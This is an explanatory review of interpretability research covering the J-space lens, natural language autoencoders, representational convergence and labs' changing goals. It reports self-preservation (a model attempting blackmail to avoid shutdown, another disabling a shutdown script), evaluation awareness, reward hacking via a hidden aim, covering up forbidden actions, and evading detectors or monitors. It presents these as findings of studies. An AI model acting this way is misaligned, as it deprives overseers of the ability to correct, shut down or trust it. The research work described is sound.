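Gurnee and colleagues designed these tests around global workspace theory, an influential account of consciousness. The theory holds that specialised systems do most of the brain's work without awareness, and that a person becomes conscious of something when it enters a small shared workspace that all those systems can read. In *Does Claude possess a conscious global workspace?*, Dehaene and Naccache (2026), two neuroscientists who helped develop the theory, call the discovery a landmark in consciousness research because it provides a mechanistic version of the theory that researchers can test. They find it most interesting that the J-space emerged from training without anyone designing it.

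Dehaene and Naccache also list differences between the brain's workspace and the J-space. Loops of activity sustain the brain's workspace, whereas a transformer passes information through its layers once per token. The theory predicts dedicated workspace neurons, but the J-space shares its neurons with everything else. They thought 25 concepts was a lot, since people can usually hold three or four things in working memory. Later tests suggested a smaller number. When the model read a list of unrelated words, the lens showed only about six of them at any point, across all layers combined.

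They also suggested a test adapted from a task in which people must avoid an obvious response. The model read a passage that implied France, then had to name either that country or a different one. Removing "France" from the earlier workspace layers barely affected the model's ability to name France when asked to, but made it about five times as likely to say "France" when it should have named another country.

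This parallel is some evidence against the view that learned cognition is alien, though it concerns how the model organises information more than which concepts it uses. The researchers were looking for a workspace, and they did not test whether a very different scheme would fit the results as well. They take no position on whether the model has experiences.

### Gaps in the lens

The lens has directions only for concepts that a single token can express. "Prompt injection", an attempt to manipulate a model through text it reads, appears as two separate words, and a concept with no short name may not appear at all. The lens also doesn't show how words relate to one another, so a list containing "user", "model" and "trick" would not show who was tricking whom.

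In roughly the first third of Sonnet 4.5's layers, the lists are mostly noise. Either those layers hold nothing that words could express, or the lens can't read what they hold. *R-lens* shows that at least some of the noise comes from the lens. Its method changes how the derivatives are calculated so that fewer errors build up on the way back from the final layer. On the word "sushi", in a question about the capital of the country it comes from, the new version shows "Japan" at layer 2, compared with layer 14 for the original. On "Verona", it ranks "Italy" first around layer 5, where the original ranks it below 1,000th. In October 2026 Anthropic described a further version, the J++ lens, which also groups similar activations and largely discards the groups that give poor readings. It revealed intermediate steps more reliably than either earlier version.

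The original lens may also work poorly on small models. *J-Lens*, a post about a failed replication on GPT-2, found that the lens did worse than the logit lens at all 11 layers tested. The replication used at most 150 passages, but Gurnee and colleagues needed only ten to beat the logit lens on Sonnet 4.5, so too little text probably doesn't fully explain the result.

Such a tool appeals to people worried about advanced AI mainly because it might reveal plans a model doesn't write down. Gurnee and colleagues tried it on a staged scenario in which Sonnet 4.5 could blackmail an executive to avoid being shut down. Early in the prompt, the lens showed the words "fake" and "fictional". The model attempted blackmail in none of 180 runs, but in 13 of 180 after the team removed the directions for words about tests and fiction. The team concluded that recognising the test had contributed to the model's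 good behaviour. The reviewer is more cautious, because removing those directions also makes the model less likely to write such words in its reasoning. It wrote that the scenario was a test 3% of the time, down from 71%, and that change alone could have affected what it did next.

It is also unclear how much the lens adds beyond reading the transcript. One commenter on the review used the lens to detect when a Qwen model was silently following hints. The lens scored 0.746, against 0.690 for a detector based on word counts, but the difference was too small to meet the standard the commenter had set in advance.

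### Describing an activation in sentences

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues wanted descriptions in full sentences without having to know the right answers in advance. Their natural language autoencoder consists of two language models, both made from the model under study. The first receives an activation h in place of a token and writes a description z, up to about 500 tokens long. The second reads only the description and outputs a vector, R(z), which should match h. Training tries to make the average of this error as small as possible:

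‖h − R(z)‖²

The first model learns by trial and error, earning a higher reward for descriptions that lead to smaller errors. The second learns by ordinary regression.

This error can be low even if the text is false or unreadable. In some early runs, the descriptions became garbled while the reconstructions improved. To prevent this, the team first trained both models on summaries in which Claude Opus 4.5 described what a language model would be attending to at the end of a passage. The team also penalised the first model for drifting too far from its initial way of writing.

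The summaries alone explained 30% to 40% of the variance, and further training raised this to between 60% and 80%. Much of the score may therefore come from describing the model's input rather than what the model is doing with it. The remaining 20% to 40% is also at least as large as what many sparse autoencoders leave unexplained.

### Editing a description

To test whether the descriptions capture anything the model uses, the team returned to the couplet about a carrot, in which an earlier Claude model had planned its rhyme. The description of Opus 4.6's activation at the end of the first line mentioned a rabbit. The researchers changed "rabbit" to "mouse", "habit" to "house" and "carrot" to "cheese", turned the original and edited descriptions back into vectors, and added the scaled difference to the model's activation. When they scaled the difference up enough, the model stopped ending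 the couplet with "rabbit" and most often used "mouse" or "house".

The edit worked only about half the time, and some of the new lines were odd, such as one that ended "a mouse in a house of a cat". The edit may also have simply made the word "mouse" more likely, since it appeared in the edited text.

A second experiment avoids that problem. The team asked Opus 4.6 for a random odd number, while a formula in its instructions rewarded even ones, and the model usually gave an even number. Changing "reward" to "penalty" in the description made the model give odd numbers more often, and had a larger effect than a random push. This is better evidence that the description captured something the model used to choose its answer, though the behaviour was fragile and the team could not reproduce it through Anthropic's public interface.

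The descriptions also led to a discovery that researchers could confirm independently. An early version of Opus 4.6 sometimes replied in Russian to English prompts. The descriptions mentioned Russian long before the reply began, which made the researchers suspect faulty training data. They then found training examples in which someone had translated the prompt into English but left the response in its original language.

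### Hidden codes and false statements

Two models trained together could develop a private code, in which an innocent-looking phrase carries information that human readers miss. To check, the team paraphrased the descriptions, shuffled their points and translated them into French. If the exact wording or order had carried a code, reconstructions from the altered descriptions should have been much worse. They were only slightly worse, and the difference did not grow during training.

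Rewriting the descriptions to make them coherent removed contradictory claims and did more damage, which suggests that the second model had been using some of those claims. So the descriptions do not seem to contain an obvious code, but they are not entirely ordinary prose.

The descriptions also contain false statements, at a rate that the team calls substantial and that stayed roughly constant throughout training. Claims about the general theme of a text are more often right than claims about names or quotations. For a passage about Korean historical records, one description mentioned a chronicle, the *Joseon Wangjo Sillok*, that did not appear in the passage. True claims were more likely to recur in the descriptions of neighbouring tokens, so the researchers trust repeated themes more than isolated details.

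On average, deleting a true claim hurt the reconstruction more than deleting a false one, but deleting a false claim related to the text hurt more than deleting an unrelated false one. This may help explain why false claims survive training. Naming the wrong chronicle still conveys to the second model that the text is about Korean history, and training rewards that information even though the claim is false.

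All these checks concern claims about the text, which anyone can compare with the original. Nobody can check a claim such as "the model suspects a test" this way, and such claims could have a higher or lower error rate.

The first model might also supply information that the activation doesn't contain. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues had AI agents investigate the model that Marks and colleagues had trained to exploit supposed biases in its scoring system. Agents with the autoencoder found the hidden aim even without access to the training data, which agents with a sparse autoencoder could not reliably do. The team had built the autoencoder from that same model, though, so its weights already held some knowledge of the biases. Extracting that knowledge is useful to an auditor, but it doesn't show that each description accurately described one activation.

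### Words and understanding

The swaps are good evidence against the expectation that a network's contents are alien, because they changed steps that a person would also name. But a method that searches for words will mostly find the parts of a model that resemble language. The lens also ranks the whole vocabulary for any vector, even a meaningless one, and a reader can often find a connection among the top entries. The successful swaps rule out imagined connections in the cases tested, but not in the rest of the model's activity.

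People can also understand some things that the model doesn't put into words. The lens showed no numbers while Sonnet 4.5 was deciding where to break a line, but researchers had already explained how an earlier Claude model tracks the character count as a position along a curve. The reviewer also notes that the lens finds a computation's variables but doesn't reveal its algorithm. For example, replacing "France" with "China" makes the model answer "Beijing", but the lens doesn't show how the model gets from a country to its capital.

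A description can also leave out something that is present in the model's internal state. In the blackmail scenario, Opus 4.6 sometimes wrote that it was being tested. The team sampled 50 tokens from each response, and the descriptions of those tokens revealed this awareness less often than the model's own text did. Even descriptions of tokens right next to such a statement did not mention it. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues also warn that a model may be unable to verbalise some information, such as the trigger for a hidden behaviour trained into it, even if other methods can detect that information.

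Dehaene and Naccache note that people often give sincere but false accounts of why they did something. They suspect that the J-space has the same weakness, and cite the finding that Claude's explanation of how it adds doesn't match the method it uses. Researchers could measure this gap by training a natural language autoencoder on a model whose method for some task is already known, such as adding with helices, and checking whether the autoencoder's descriptions reveal the method or only the numbers.

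## Whether other networks, and people, use the same concepts

Researchers found most of the familiar concepts described so far by looking for them inside a single model. Comparing models is a fairer test of the expectation that learned concepts would be alien. If networks with different designs and data learn the same concepts, those concepts probably reflect the world more than accidents of training, and people might share them for the same reason.

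### Two theories of convergence

John Wentworth, an AI alignment researcher, stated the natural abstraction hypothesis in 2021 in *Testing The Natural Abstraction Hypothesis*. It has three parts:

1. Most physical systems have a short summary that contains everything relevant to distant parts of the world.
2. These summaries are the concepts people use in everyday thought and language.
3. A wide variety of minds will learn roughly the same summaries.

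A gear contains a huge number of atoms, but its angle of rotation is enough to predict what the rest of the gearbox will do. *Natural Latents* (2025) formalizes this kind of summary and suggests why different minds might converge on the same concepts. A mind with limited capacity would want the smallest summary that still links one part of the world to another. A mind that can't rely on any single observation would want whatever it can work out from each of several observations separately. Under certain conditions, the same variable meets both needs. This hasn't been proved for trained networks, so it offers only an intuition about them.

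The third part could be true without the second, in which case AI systems would share concepts that people lack. In the comments on *Testing The Natural Abstraction Hypothesis*, one reader accepted that useful abstractions exist but doubted that they are unique, since even people from different cultures and academic fields divide up the world differently. Another described traditional Polynesian navigators, who imagine a third island and track its position against the stars as they sail. Some Western anthropologists mistook this island for an emergency refuge. Wentworth replied that minds need not all use the same abstractions, and that people on a tropical island, for example, may have no concept of snow. He claims that there are no near-copies of "snow" that another mind might use instead, so two minds that both have the concept can be sure they mean the same thing.

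Huh, Cheung and colleagues argued in *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (2024) that neural networks with different training goals, data and types of input are converging on a shared statistical model of reality. They reasoned that fewer representations work for many tasks than for one, that larger networks are more likely to find the best of them, and that training favours simple solutions. Their mathematical argument assumes that images and text carry the same information about the world. They acknowledge that this is not true in practice, since a photograph cannot convey a statement such as "I believe in the freedom of speech".

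### Few neurons recur

Gurnee, Horsley and colleagues (2024), in *Universal Neurons in GPT2 Language Models*, looked for the same neurons in five copies of GPT-2 that differed only in their random starting weights. They ran the copies on 100 million tokens and measured how strongly each neuron correlated with its best match in every other copy. As a baseline, they used the neuron's correlation with its best match among random mixtures of neurons. In the medium-sized model, only 1,253 of 98,304 neurons, or about 1.3%, beat the baseline by more than 0.5 on average. The share was 4.2% in the small model. The threshold is arbitrary, but these were the most favourable conditions for finding matches.

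The neurons that did recur usually had clear meanings. One responds when the previous token contains a comma, and another to medical text. *Universal Neurons in GPT-2* (2025) found that removing such neurons significantly raised the model's loss, and that over 80% of them remained universal at later stages of training.

These results suggest that labels for one model's neurons can't simply be reused on another. They are weaker evidence about whether networks share concepts, because two networks can store the same concept along different directions, or divide the same subject between neurons in different ways. They are also compatible with Cammarata's claim that most neurons are readable, since a neuron can have a clear meaning even if no neuron in another network matches it.

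Whole layers match across networks better than individual neurons do. Huh and colleagues review experiments in which researchers connected the early layers of one image classifier to the later layers of another, with a simple trained map in between, and the combined network still worked well. This was true even when one network had been trained on pictures of objects and the other on pictures of places.

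### What inflates a similarity score

Two networks' activations have no coordinates in common, so researchers compare how each network arranges the same inputs. To compare a vision model with a language model, they use images paired with captions. Huh and colleagues found the k images nearest to image i according to the vision model, and the k captions nearest to caption i according to the language model, and measured the overlap:

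sᵢ = |Nᵢ(vision) ∩ Nᵢ(language)| / k

Huh and colleagues averaged the score over 1,024 pairs from Wikipedia, with k = 10. Better language models scored higher, but the highest score was only 0.16, meaning the two models shared an average of 1.6 of each item's ten neighbours. Chance would give about 0.01. They left open whether 0.16 was a strong or a weak result.

Another common measure, linear CKA, takes into account all the similarities at once. If the rows of X and Y are the two networks' vectors for the same inputs, with the averages subtracted, it is

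‖XᵀY‖² / (‖XᵀX‖ ‖YᵀY‖)

This measure equals 1 if one set of vectors is a rotated copy of the other. But it can also be high for unrelated networks. For n inputs and two sets of independent random vectors with d coordinates, it is about d/(n + d). With 1,024 inputs, that is 0.5 for vectors with 1,024 coordinates and 0.8 for vectors with 4,096. Real activations vary less evenly than random numbers, so the effect is smaller for them, but wider models still look more alike just because they are wider.

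Depth adds a second distortion, because researchers usually compare every layer of one model with every layer of the other and report the best match. A 24-layer model and a 32-layer model have 768 pairs of layers to compare, and any pair could score high by chance.

Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026), in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, corrected for both effects by shuffling the pairs, so that images no longer matched their captions, and repeating the whole analysis, including the search for the best layers. If τ is a score that only 5% of the shuffled runs exceed, and the maximum possible score is 1, the corrected score is

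max((s − τ)/(1 − τ), 0)

The correction reduces a raw similarity score of 0.6 to 0.2 if shuffled data often reaches 0.5. With linear CKA as the measure of similarity, it lowered the correlation between a language model's ability and its similarity to vision models from 0.86 to 0.45. With shared neighbours as the measure, the correlation stayed near 0.85. Gröger and colleagues concluded that networks are becoming more alike in which things they represent as near each other, but not in how far apart they represent them.

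### Vehicles, but not the same car

Koepke, Zverev and colleagues (2026) argue in *Back into Plato's Cave* that even the agreement about neighbours is coarse. Among 1,024 images, a car's nearest neighbours may just be other vehicles, because nothing closer is available. With millions of images, the vision model can find a car in the same pose, while the language model finds a caption about the same model of car.

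When Koepke and colleagues enlarged the set to 15 million pairs, the overlap between a vision model and a language model fell from 0.135 to 0.008. The drop did not come from the measure alone, because two models that both handled text, or both handled images, still scored between 0.35 and 0.62 on the larger sets. The agreement between vision and language was stable only when the researchers counted the nearest 1% of the set as neighbours, instead of a fixed number. Longer captions increased the agreement, but the gains levelled off after 100 to 250 words. The trend that Huh and colleagues had reported also did not continue in newer language models, at least when Koepke and colleagues ranked the models by tests of reasoning and knowledge.

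Herbst, Roschmann and colleagues (2026) replied in November, in *Where Does Alignment Emerge and What Does It Mean?*, that the trend does continue if the captions are good enough. With detailed captions written by people, a language model's score on a general knowledge test correlated at 0.66 with its similarity to a vision model, compared with 0.46 for the Wikipedia captions. Mathematical ability did not correlate significantly with this similarity. The overlap between vision and language models exceeded 0.3 on the better captions, while the overlap between models of the same type reached about 0.5. But Herbst and colleagues also used sets of 1,024 pairs, so their results support the trend but don't show that the agreement is any finer.

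*The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026) raises the possibility that some of the apparent convergence may be spurious correlation. Shuffling the pairs rules out pure chance, but models might still agree because they all learned from what people chose to photograph and put online.

Networks evidently share broad categories, but there is only weak evidence that networks given different kinds of input share anything more detailed. This counts against the strong form of the Platonic hypothesis. It isn't evidence that networks use concepts alien to humans, since people also notice details such as a car's pose and model.

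### Translation without a dictionary

If two networks arrange their concepts in the same way, we should be able to match the concepts without any examples of which ones correspond, like laying one unlabelled map over another. Jha, Zhang and colleagues did this in *Harnessing the Universal Geometry of Embeddings* (2025) for text embedding models, which turn a passage into a single vector for use in search. Their method, vec2vec, receives vectors from two models for entirely different passages. It learns to translate between the models so that a separate network can't distinguish translated vectors from real ones, and translating a vector there and back returns roughly the original.

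The table shows how often the translated vector's nearest neighbour was the vector for the same passage. In these four cases the untranslated vectors almost never matched. Jha and colleagues trained the translators only on questions and answers from Wikipedia.

| Translation | Wikipedia questions and answers | Tweets | Medical records |
|---|---|---|---|
| Granite to GTR | 99% | 99% | 60% |
| Stella to GTR | 100% | 100% | 56% |
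| GTE to GTR | 91% | 95% | 12% |
| GTR to E5 | 84% | 53% | 1% |

For questions and medical records, each search covered 8,192 candidates, so even 12% is far above chance. The sharp drop on medical records looks like the same problem as with cars. For GTR to E5, the translated vectors were almost as close to their targets as before (a cosine similarity of 0.82, down from 0.83), but medical records resemble each other, so a small error can lead to the wrong match.

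*mini-vec2vec* (Dar, 2025) repeated the main experiment with a much simpler method, which clusters each model's vectors, matches the two sets of clusters by comparing the distances within each set, and then finds a rotation from one model's vectors to the other's. Dar reports that it matched or outperformed the original with 60,000 passages instead of two million, and without the unstable training. If a linear map close to a rotation is enough, the models' representations must be very similar in shape. However, they are all text models that learned from human writing. *Platonic Representations in the Human Brain* (2026) uses Dar's method to translate between different people's brain responses to images, again without paired examples.

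Translation between images and text is possible but crude. Schnaus, Dagès and colleagues (2026), in *Shared Geometry As A Rosetta Stone*, found that vec2vec did little better than chance at it. With their own method, the right caption for an image would rank about 1,540th out of 10,000 on average, compared with about sixth for CLIP, a model trained on 400 million captioned images. Their method still sorted small pictures into ten categories with 47% accuracy, which fits the finding that vision and language models share mainly broad categories.

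### Patterns people do not see

The best-known evidence for non-human concepts comes from adversarial examples, which for images can involve changes too small for people to notice. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* (Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues, 2019) argued that such changes exploit real patterns. Suppose a label y is 1 or −1 and f(x) is the value of a feature of image x. The feature is useful if y·f(x) is positive on average. It is robust if this remains true after an adversary makes the worst small change to each image. A feature can be useful without being robust, and training a classifier only for accuracy does not penalize it for using such a feature.

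They tested this by altering images so that a classifier mistook them for another class, then labelling them with that class. A picture that still looked like a dog to people might be labelled "cat". They trained a new classifier on only these images and tested it on ordinary ones. With ten classes, it was right 63% of the time, compared with 95% after normal training and 10% for guessing. Because the visible contents were unrelated to the labels, the new classifier must have learned from the invisible changes, and what it learned also applied to real photographs.

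This is strong evidence that image classifiers use information that people don't consciously see, but later work limited the conclusion. Preetum Nakkiran showed in 2019 that some adversarial examples can be built to teach a new classifier nothing useful, so not all of them depend on useful features. Ang Li and colleagues (2023), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features*, found that the non-robust features were of little use to networks trained in other ways, such as by filling in missing parts of images. That suggests these features are closer to shortcuts for one type of training than to an alternative set of concepts that all networks converge on. Adversarial changes can influence people too. Veerabadran and colleagues reported in 2023 that when people had to choose which of two altered photographs looked more like a cat, they picked the one altered towards "cat" slightly more often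 than chance.

### What AlphaZero knows about chess

Chess is a better test of what happens above human level. AlphaZero never saw human games, so it could not have copied its concepts from people. *Acquisition of Chess Knowledge in AlphaZero* (McGrath et al., 2022) used linear probes on the network's activations to predict concepts that human players use, many of them taken from the hand-written scoring rules of an older chess program. The probes could predict many of these concepts, including the balance of material and threats of checkmate, and the researchers could track how they emerged during training.

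A superhuman system independently learned much of what people know about chess, but the probes don't show whether it uses these concepts or what else it learned.

Schut and colleagues (2023), in *Bridging the Human-AI Knowledge Gap*, looked for the rest. They compared the line of play that AlphaZero preferred in a position with a worse line it had considered, and searched for a sparse direction v that gave the better line a higher value:

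v·z(better) ≥ v·z(worse)

Here z is the network's activation for a position along that line. A direction had to pass two tests to be kept. First, an earlier, weaker version of AlphaZero had to improve at new positions involving the concept after training on examples of it. Second, the direction had to fit the activations from AlphaZero's own games better than those from games between human experts.

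They then gave four top grandmasters chess puzzles based on these concepts. The grandmasters first tried the puzzles unaided, then studied AlphaZero's moves, and finally tried new puzzles on the same concepts. All four did better on the new puzzles, but four people are too few to tell how much of the gain came from the concepts rather than practice. The method also discarded any concept that the weaker network could not learn from examples, so it probably favoured concepts that are easy to teach.

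Even so, the result fits Olah's hope that people could grasp such abstractions with effort, and it supports a mild version of the claim that the networks' contents would be alien. The grandmasters learned from example moves rather than from a definition, and nobody knows how much of AlphaZero's advantage comes from concepts that people could learn this way. In *The Legibility Problem*, an essay on AI in science, Carter (2026) notes that the best chess engines often play "too far past the human frontier" for people to understand them fully. He expects AI scientists to produce findings in concepts that don't map onto human ones, and a scientist, unlike a chess engine, can change the terms it uses to describe the world.

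### Networks that did not learn from human text

Most evidence from language models is open to the objection that they learned from human writing. Human concepts make it easier to predict what people write, so finding those concepts in Claude or Llama is weak evidence that a mind that hadn't learned from human writing would develop them too. A commenter on Wentworth's post gave the same point as a reason for hope, writing that a system that has to predict English captions has an incentive to learn the abstractions of English.

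This is a good objection, and it makes the results on truth, cities and rhymes much weaker evidence for natural abstractions. It weakens them less as evidence about language models, which Yudkowsky's entry 33 explicitly covered. Huh and colleagues concede a version of the objection, that developers often try to build systems that reason like people, which could produce human-like representations even if other kinds of intelligence are possible. They also limit their hypothesis to systems that perform many tasks, since a system built for one purpose may do better with shortcuts.

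AlphaZero is the strongest counterexample, but people invented chess, and any good player has to keep track of material. Scientific models give a broader test because their data come from nature. *InterPLM* (Simon and Zou, 2024) trained sparse autoencoders on ESM-2, a protein model. In a single layer, up to 2,548 features matched known biological concepts, such as binding sites, covering up to 143 concepts in all. ESM-2 learned only from protein sequences, so it found these concepts without reading any biology. As with the chess probes, the comparison could only identify concepts already on the researchers' list.

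Schnaus and colleagues cite a 2025 study by Edamadaka and colleagues that also found similar representations in nearly sixty scientific models of molecules, materials and proteins. But for structures very different from their training data, nearly all the models produced representations that held little information. *Platonic Representation Hypothesis on World Models* (2026) tested networks that learn to predict how an environment will change, which are closer to the planning systems Yudkowsky had in mind. It reports evidence that networks learning the same environment converge, within limits set by their architecture. Neither study shows that people would recognise the shared representations.

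Reinforcement learning, which trains a system by rewarding success, could also change the concepts language models use. A model that learns from human text and then practises mathematics or programming for long enough might keep its human concepts, refine them, or add others that the text never contained. Researchers could test this by adapting the chess study, comparing a model before and after such training and looking for directions that improve its answers but fit human-written solutions poorly. They could then check whether experts can learn from these directions, as the grandmasters did.

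## Whether complete understanding still looks attainable

Google DeepMind and Anthropic did much of the work described so far, and since 2025 both have stopped treating complete understanding of models as their interpretability teams' main goal. Their researchers have seen many unpublished failures, so their choice of what to work on is also evidence about whether complete understanding is attainable. It is weaker evidence than an experiment, because people can drop a project that is going well to work on something more important.

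### What the laboratories said

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, made the most hopeful forecast in *The Urgency of Interpretability* in April 2025. He wanted something like an MRI scan for AI that would probably reveal most kinds of problem, including tendencies to deceive or seek power. He said he would bet strongly on having one within five to ten years, and that Anthropic aimed to detect most model problems reliably by 2027. He worried that the scan might come too late, because he thought extremely powerful AI could arrive in 2026 or 2027.

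Anthropic had found about 30 million features in Claude 3 Sonnet, but Amodei thought even a small model might contain a billion concepts or more. By that estimate, Anthropic had found around 3% of them. This percentage is meaningful only if there is a fixed set of concepts to count, which the experiments with dictionaries of different sizes make doubtful.

Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind thought the field's most ambitious vision was "probably dead", according to Robert Wiblin, who interviewed him for the 80,000 Hours podcast in September 2025. *Interview Neel Nanda on the race to read AI minds* quotes Nanda as saying that full understanding "hasn't really panned out". He saw no realistic way to understand enough of a model to give the robust guarantees some people want.

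His team explained its change of direction that December in Google DeepMind's *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*. The team had been trying to reverse-engineer whole networks. It now picks a problem that matters for safety, finds a measurable version of it in current models, and tries the simplest methods first.

Some of the team's reasons were about difficulty. It was disappointed by the field's progress, including its own. Dictionaries left errors that showed no sign of going away, models compensated for ablated parts, and models designed to be readable looked unlikely to become efficient enough for frontier use. Newer models added a difficulty that earlier ones hardly had. An attribution graph explains one token, but a model working as an agent may write thousands, call outside tools and read the results. Each token is chosen partly at random and becomes input for the next, so explaining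 a whole episode means following a long chain of separate computations.

Researchers also changed their approach because they had new opportunities. By late 2025 models were doing things worth explaining, such as recognising tests and exploiting flaws in how they were scored, and researchers could plant a hidden goal in a model to practise finding it. The researchers at Google DeepMind think the strongest argument for the new approach is its likely impact. They reply "Maybe?" to the objection that they are just giving up, and say they are giving up on complete reverse-engineering but not on making advanced AI go well. They can't rule out that complete reverse-engineering would succeed with more time, and they think some people should keep trying.

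A year later, on 3 December 2026, Lindsey described a similar shift at Anthropic in *Interpretability team priorities update*. The team had historically aimed to understand models fully by breaking them into interpretable parts. Over the previous year it had moved towards work likely to help with safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months, and towards research that describes models at other levels of abstraction.

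Lindsey's first reasons are about urgency. Claude and other AI systems have attacked real computer systems and tried to cover up forbidden actions, and explaining why often requires knowing what was happening inside the model at the time. Anthropic also wants to catch such behaviour as it happens and to predict how training will change a model.

### What a change of plan shows

It makes sense to pursue complete understanding as long as its value, multiplied by the probability of success, exceeds the value of the best alternative. A researcher who switches to the alternative may have come to think that success is less likely or that the alternative is more valuable. DeepMind gave both reasons. Anthropic's main reasons concern the value of the alternative, so its announcement is weaker evidence about whether complete understanding is possible.

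Google DeepMind particularly values work that pays off within two to five years, in case AGI arrives that soon. If it does, even a method certain to succeed in fifteen years would be worth little. The announcements are therefore better evidence for Yudkowsky's forecast, which was about what people would know by the time they needed it, than for the view that networks are unintelligible in principle.

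The two laboratories did not reach their decisions independently, either. DeepMind's post thanks Lindsey and several of his colleagues for comments, and its main example is a project by his team. Amodei, who had also worked closely with leading researchers, made his much more hopeful forecast only eight months before that post. Expert opinion that changes this quickly deserves only modest weight.

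In the comments on *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, a researcher who had deliberately left interpretability out of a 2021 survey of safety problems called the outcome "entirely foreseeable". Another commenter objected to the new approach, arguing that Newton and Darwin could not have said in advance what their theories would be useful for. *The Pragmatic Interpretability Trap* adds that if researchers must always beat methods that need fewer resources on some measurable task, the work that survives will be whatever performs best on those tasks, whether or not it produces understanding. If these critics of the new approach are right, slow progress from now on will be partly due to a lack of effort.

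Many people are still trying to reverse-engineer neural networks. Shallow Review's *Reverse engineering*, an entry in a survey of AI safety research, lists this as a current agenda, with high-confidence audits of models among its aims. Cammarata has become more optimistic. Companies are also interested in buying the tools. The Information's *OpenAI Explored $5 Billion–Plus Acquisition of Startup That Decodes How AI ‘Thinks’* reports that OpenAI's leaders spoke several times with Goodfire in the summer of 2026, while staff were trying to understand how the company's AI had caused security breaches. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, published that November, names Goodfire as one of four outside groups assessing the company's models and safeguards. This interest is good evidence that partial understanding is useful, but a company can want a tool for investigating breaches without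 believing that anyone will ever understand a whole model.

### Finding a mechanism and ruling one out

Google DeepMind's main example, in which Lindsey's team at Anthropic steered Claude Sonnet 4.5 to be less aware of being tested, shows how much partial understanding can achieve. The team understood very little of the model, but subtracting one direction raised the measured rate of misaligned behaviour from 0% to about 8%. The direction might also have contained something that caused bad behaviour by itself. Google DeepMind doubts this but says that anyone repeating the method should check.

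Developers sometimes try to make a model "unlearn" hazardous knowledge, such as how to carry out cyberattacks, and then test whether it still answers questions about it. By examining neurons, Shone and Dunlap found that most of the unlearning methods they tested seem to hide the knowledge instead of removing it. They only needed to find the mechanism that hid it to show this. Finding nothing would not have shown that the knowledge was gone, because it could have been somewhere they had not looked.

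A little probability theory makes the difference clearer. Let p be the probability that a model contains some harmful mechanism, and d the probability that a search would find the mechanism if it were there. Assuming no false alarms, a search that finds nothing lowers the probability to

p(1 − d) / (1 − pd)

If p is 10%, a search with d = 90% that finds nothing lowers it to about 1.1%. But d can be low even when coverage is high. A dictionary might explain 90% of the variance in a model's activations and still have only a 20% chance of including the rare feature that triggers the mechanism. Finding nothing would then lower the probability only from 10% to about 8%.

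Researchers can estimate d by planting mechanisms in models and counting how many a second team finds. Marks and colleagues ran such an exercise on their model with a hidden aim. Google DeepMind admires the exercise but points out that the investigators could search a dataset containing some of the suspicious training documents, so some of the successful methods amounted to sophisticated text searches. Investigators would have no such documents for a mechanism that arose by accident.

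The estimate could also go out of date. A commenter on *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability* argues that when developers use a detector to improve a model, they create pressure for the model to evade it, even if they never train against it directly. A high d on planted mechanisms would then be weak evidence about the mechanisms that survived that pressure.

So researchers can rule out some familiar kinds of mechanism with reasonable confidence without understanding everything. But if nobody knows what the mechanism would look like, or if training may have hidden it, d will be high only when researchers can account for nearly all of what the model computes.

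### Reasoning that models do not write down

Reading the reasoning a model wrote before it acted has often been the easiest way to learn why it did something. Google DeepMind investigated why Gemini 2.5 Pro, while solving mathematics problems, sometimes disabled a script that would have shut it down. Its written reasoning suggested that it was confused by two instructions, one to finish the problems and one to allow the shutdown. When the researchers stated in the prompt that the shutdown took priority, the model always complied, so they didn't have to examine its activations.

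Reading a model's written reasoning is becoming a less reliable way to understand the model. Lindsey reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, and that OpenAI found the written reasoning of GPT-6 Astra harder to monitor than that of GPT-5.6 Sol. The Claude result concerns what the model can do without writing out its reasoning, not how often it does so. OpenAI's result bears more directly on whether written reasoning is still reliable. Neither result shows that a model is hiding its reasoning on purpose.

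If more of the reasoning happens inside the model, reading activations becomes more valuable and probably harder, since there are more unwritten steps to recover. Existing tools can recover some of them. While auditing Claude Opus 4.6 before its release, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues used their natural language autoencoders to find cases where the model believed it was being tested but its output did not mention this. They supported these findings with other methods. Nobody has shown how many such cases the tool missed.

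### The compression argument

Dan Hendrycks and Laura Hiscott made the best-known argument that complete understanding is out of reach, in AI Frontiers' *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability* (2025). It goes roughly like this:

1. A model's abilities lie in its weights, which take up terabytes in the most advanced models.
2. To understand the model, people need a description short enough to work with, ideally one that fits in short-term memory. That means about a paragraph, or less than a kilobyte.
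3. If so short a description captured the model's behaviour, engineers could probably have built something far smaller in the first place.
4. A short description must therefore leave things out, and it will tend to leave out edge cases, where no simple rule gives the right answer.
5. Edge cases are often where the danger lies.

The third premise is surely right that a complete description wouldn't fit in a paragraph. A terabyte of weights is a billion times larger than a kilobyte of text, and a complete description of a model that stores millions of facts must include them. But the size of the weights doesn't show how long the description has to be, because training doesn't optimize for the most compact solution. For example, the network that adds modulo 113 has 512 neurons, but four steps are enough to describe its method.

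The second premise is much weaker. Nobody can remember all of the Linux kernel's code, but programmers understand it well enough to find and fix bugs because they can look up the relevant part. As Hubinger described it, Olah originally hoped for code of about that size. On this view, people understand a model if they can answer any particular question about it, given enough time.

A commenter on *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability* makes the good point in reply that to be certain of an answer, you also have to show that no hidden structure elsewhere in the model would change it, which requires dealing with the whole model. Programmers can often rely on boundaries between the parts of a program, but a transformer has fewer of them because all its layers share one residual stream.

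How much this matters is partly an empirical question. Arora and colleagues could explain subject-verb agreement while ignoring all but a few hundred neurons, which suggests that looking things up often works in practice. Gross and colleagues found the opposite when they wanted a guarantee, even for a tiny network. Their experiment is stronger evidence for the pessimistic conclusion than the size of the weights is.

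Google DeepMind's experience fits the fourth premise. Its team thinks networks have some legible structure, which shows the main factors behind their behaviour, and a long tail of messy heuristics that also matter for performance. The team attributes the field's successes to the legible part and sees little progress on the rest. This is an impression rather than a measurement, but it comes from a team that has tried most of the methods.

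Hendrycks and Hiscott recommend working from the top down, as meteorologists do when they forecast the weather without tracking every molecule. This means finding patterns across many neurons that represent something like honesty, and strengthening or weakening them. But a single pattern for honesty is an even shorter description than a circuit, so by their own argument it must lose edge cases too. The weather analogy is also imperfect. Forecasters can ignore individual molecules because their differences average out, but a rare trigger in a network might matter because its effect does not average out.

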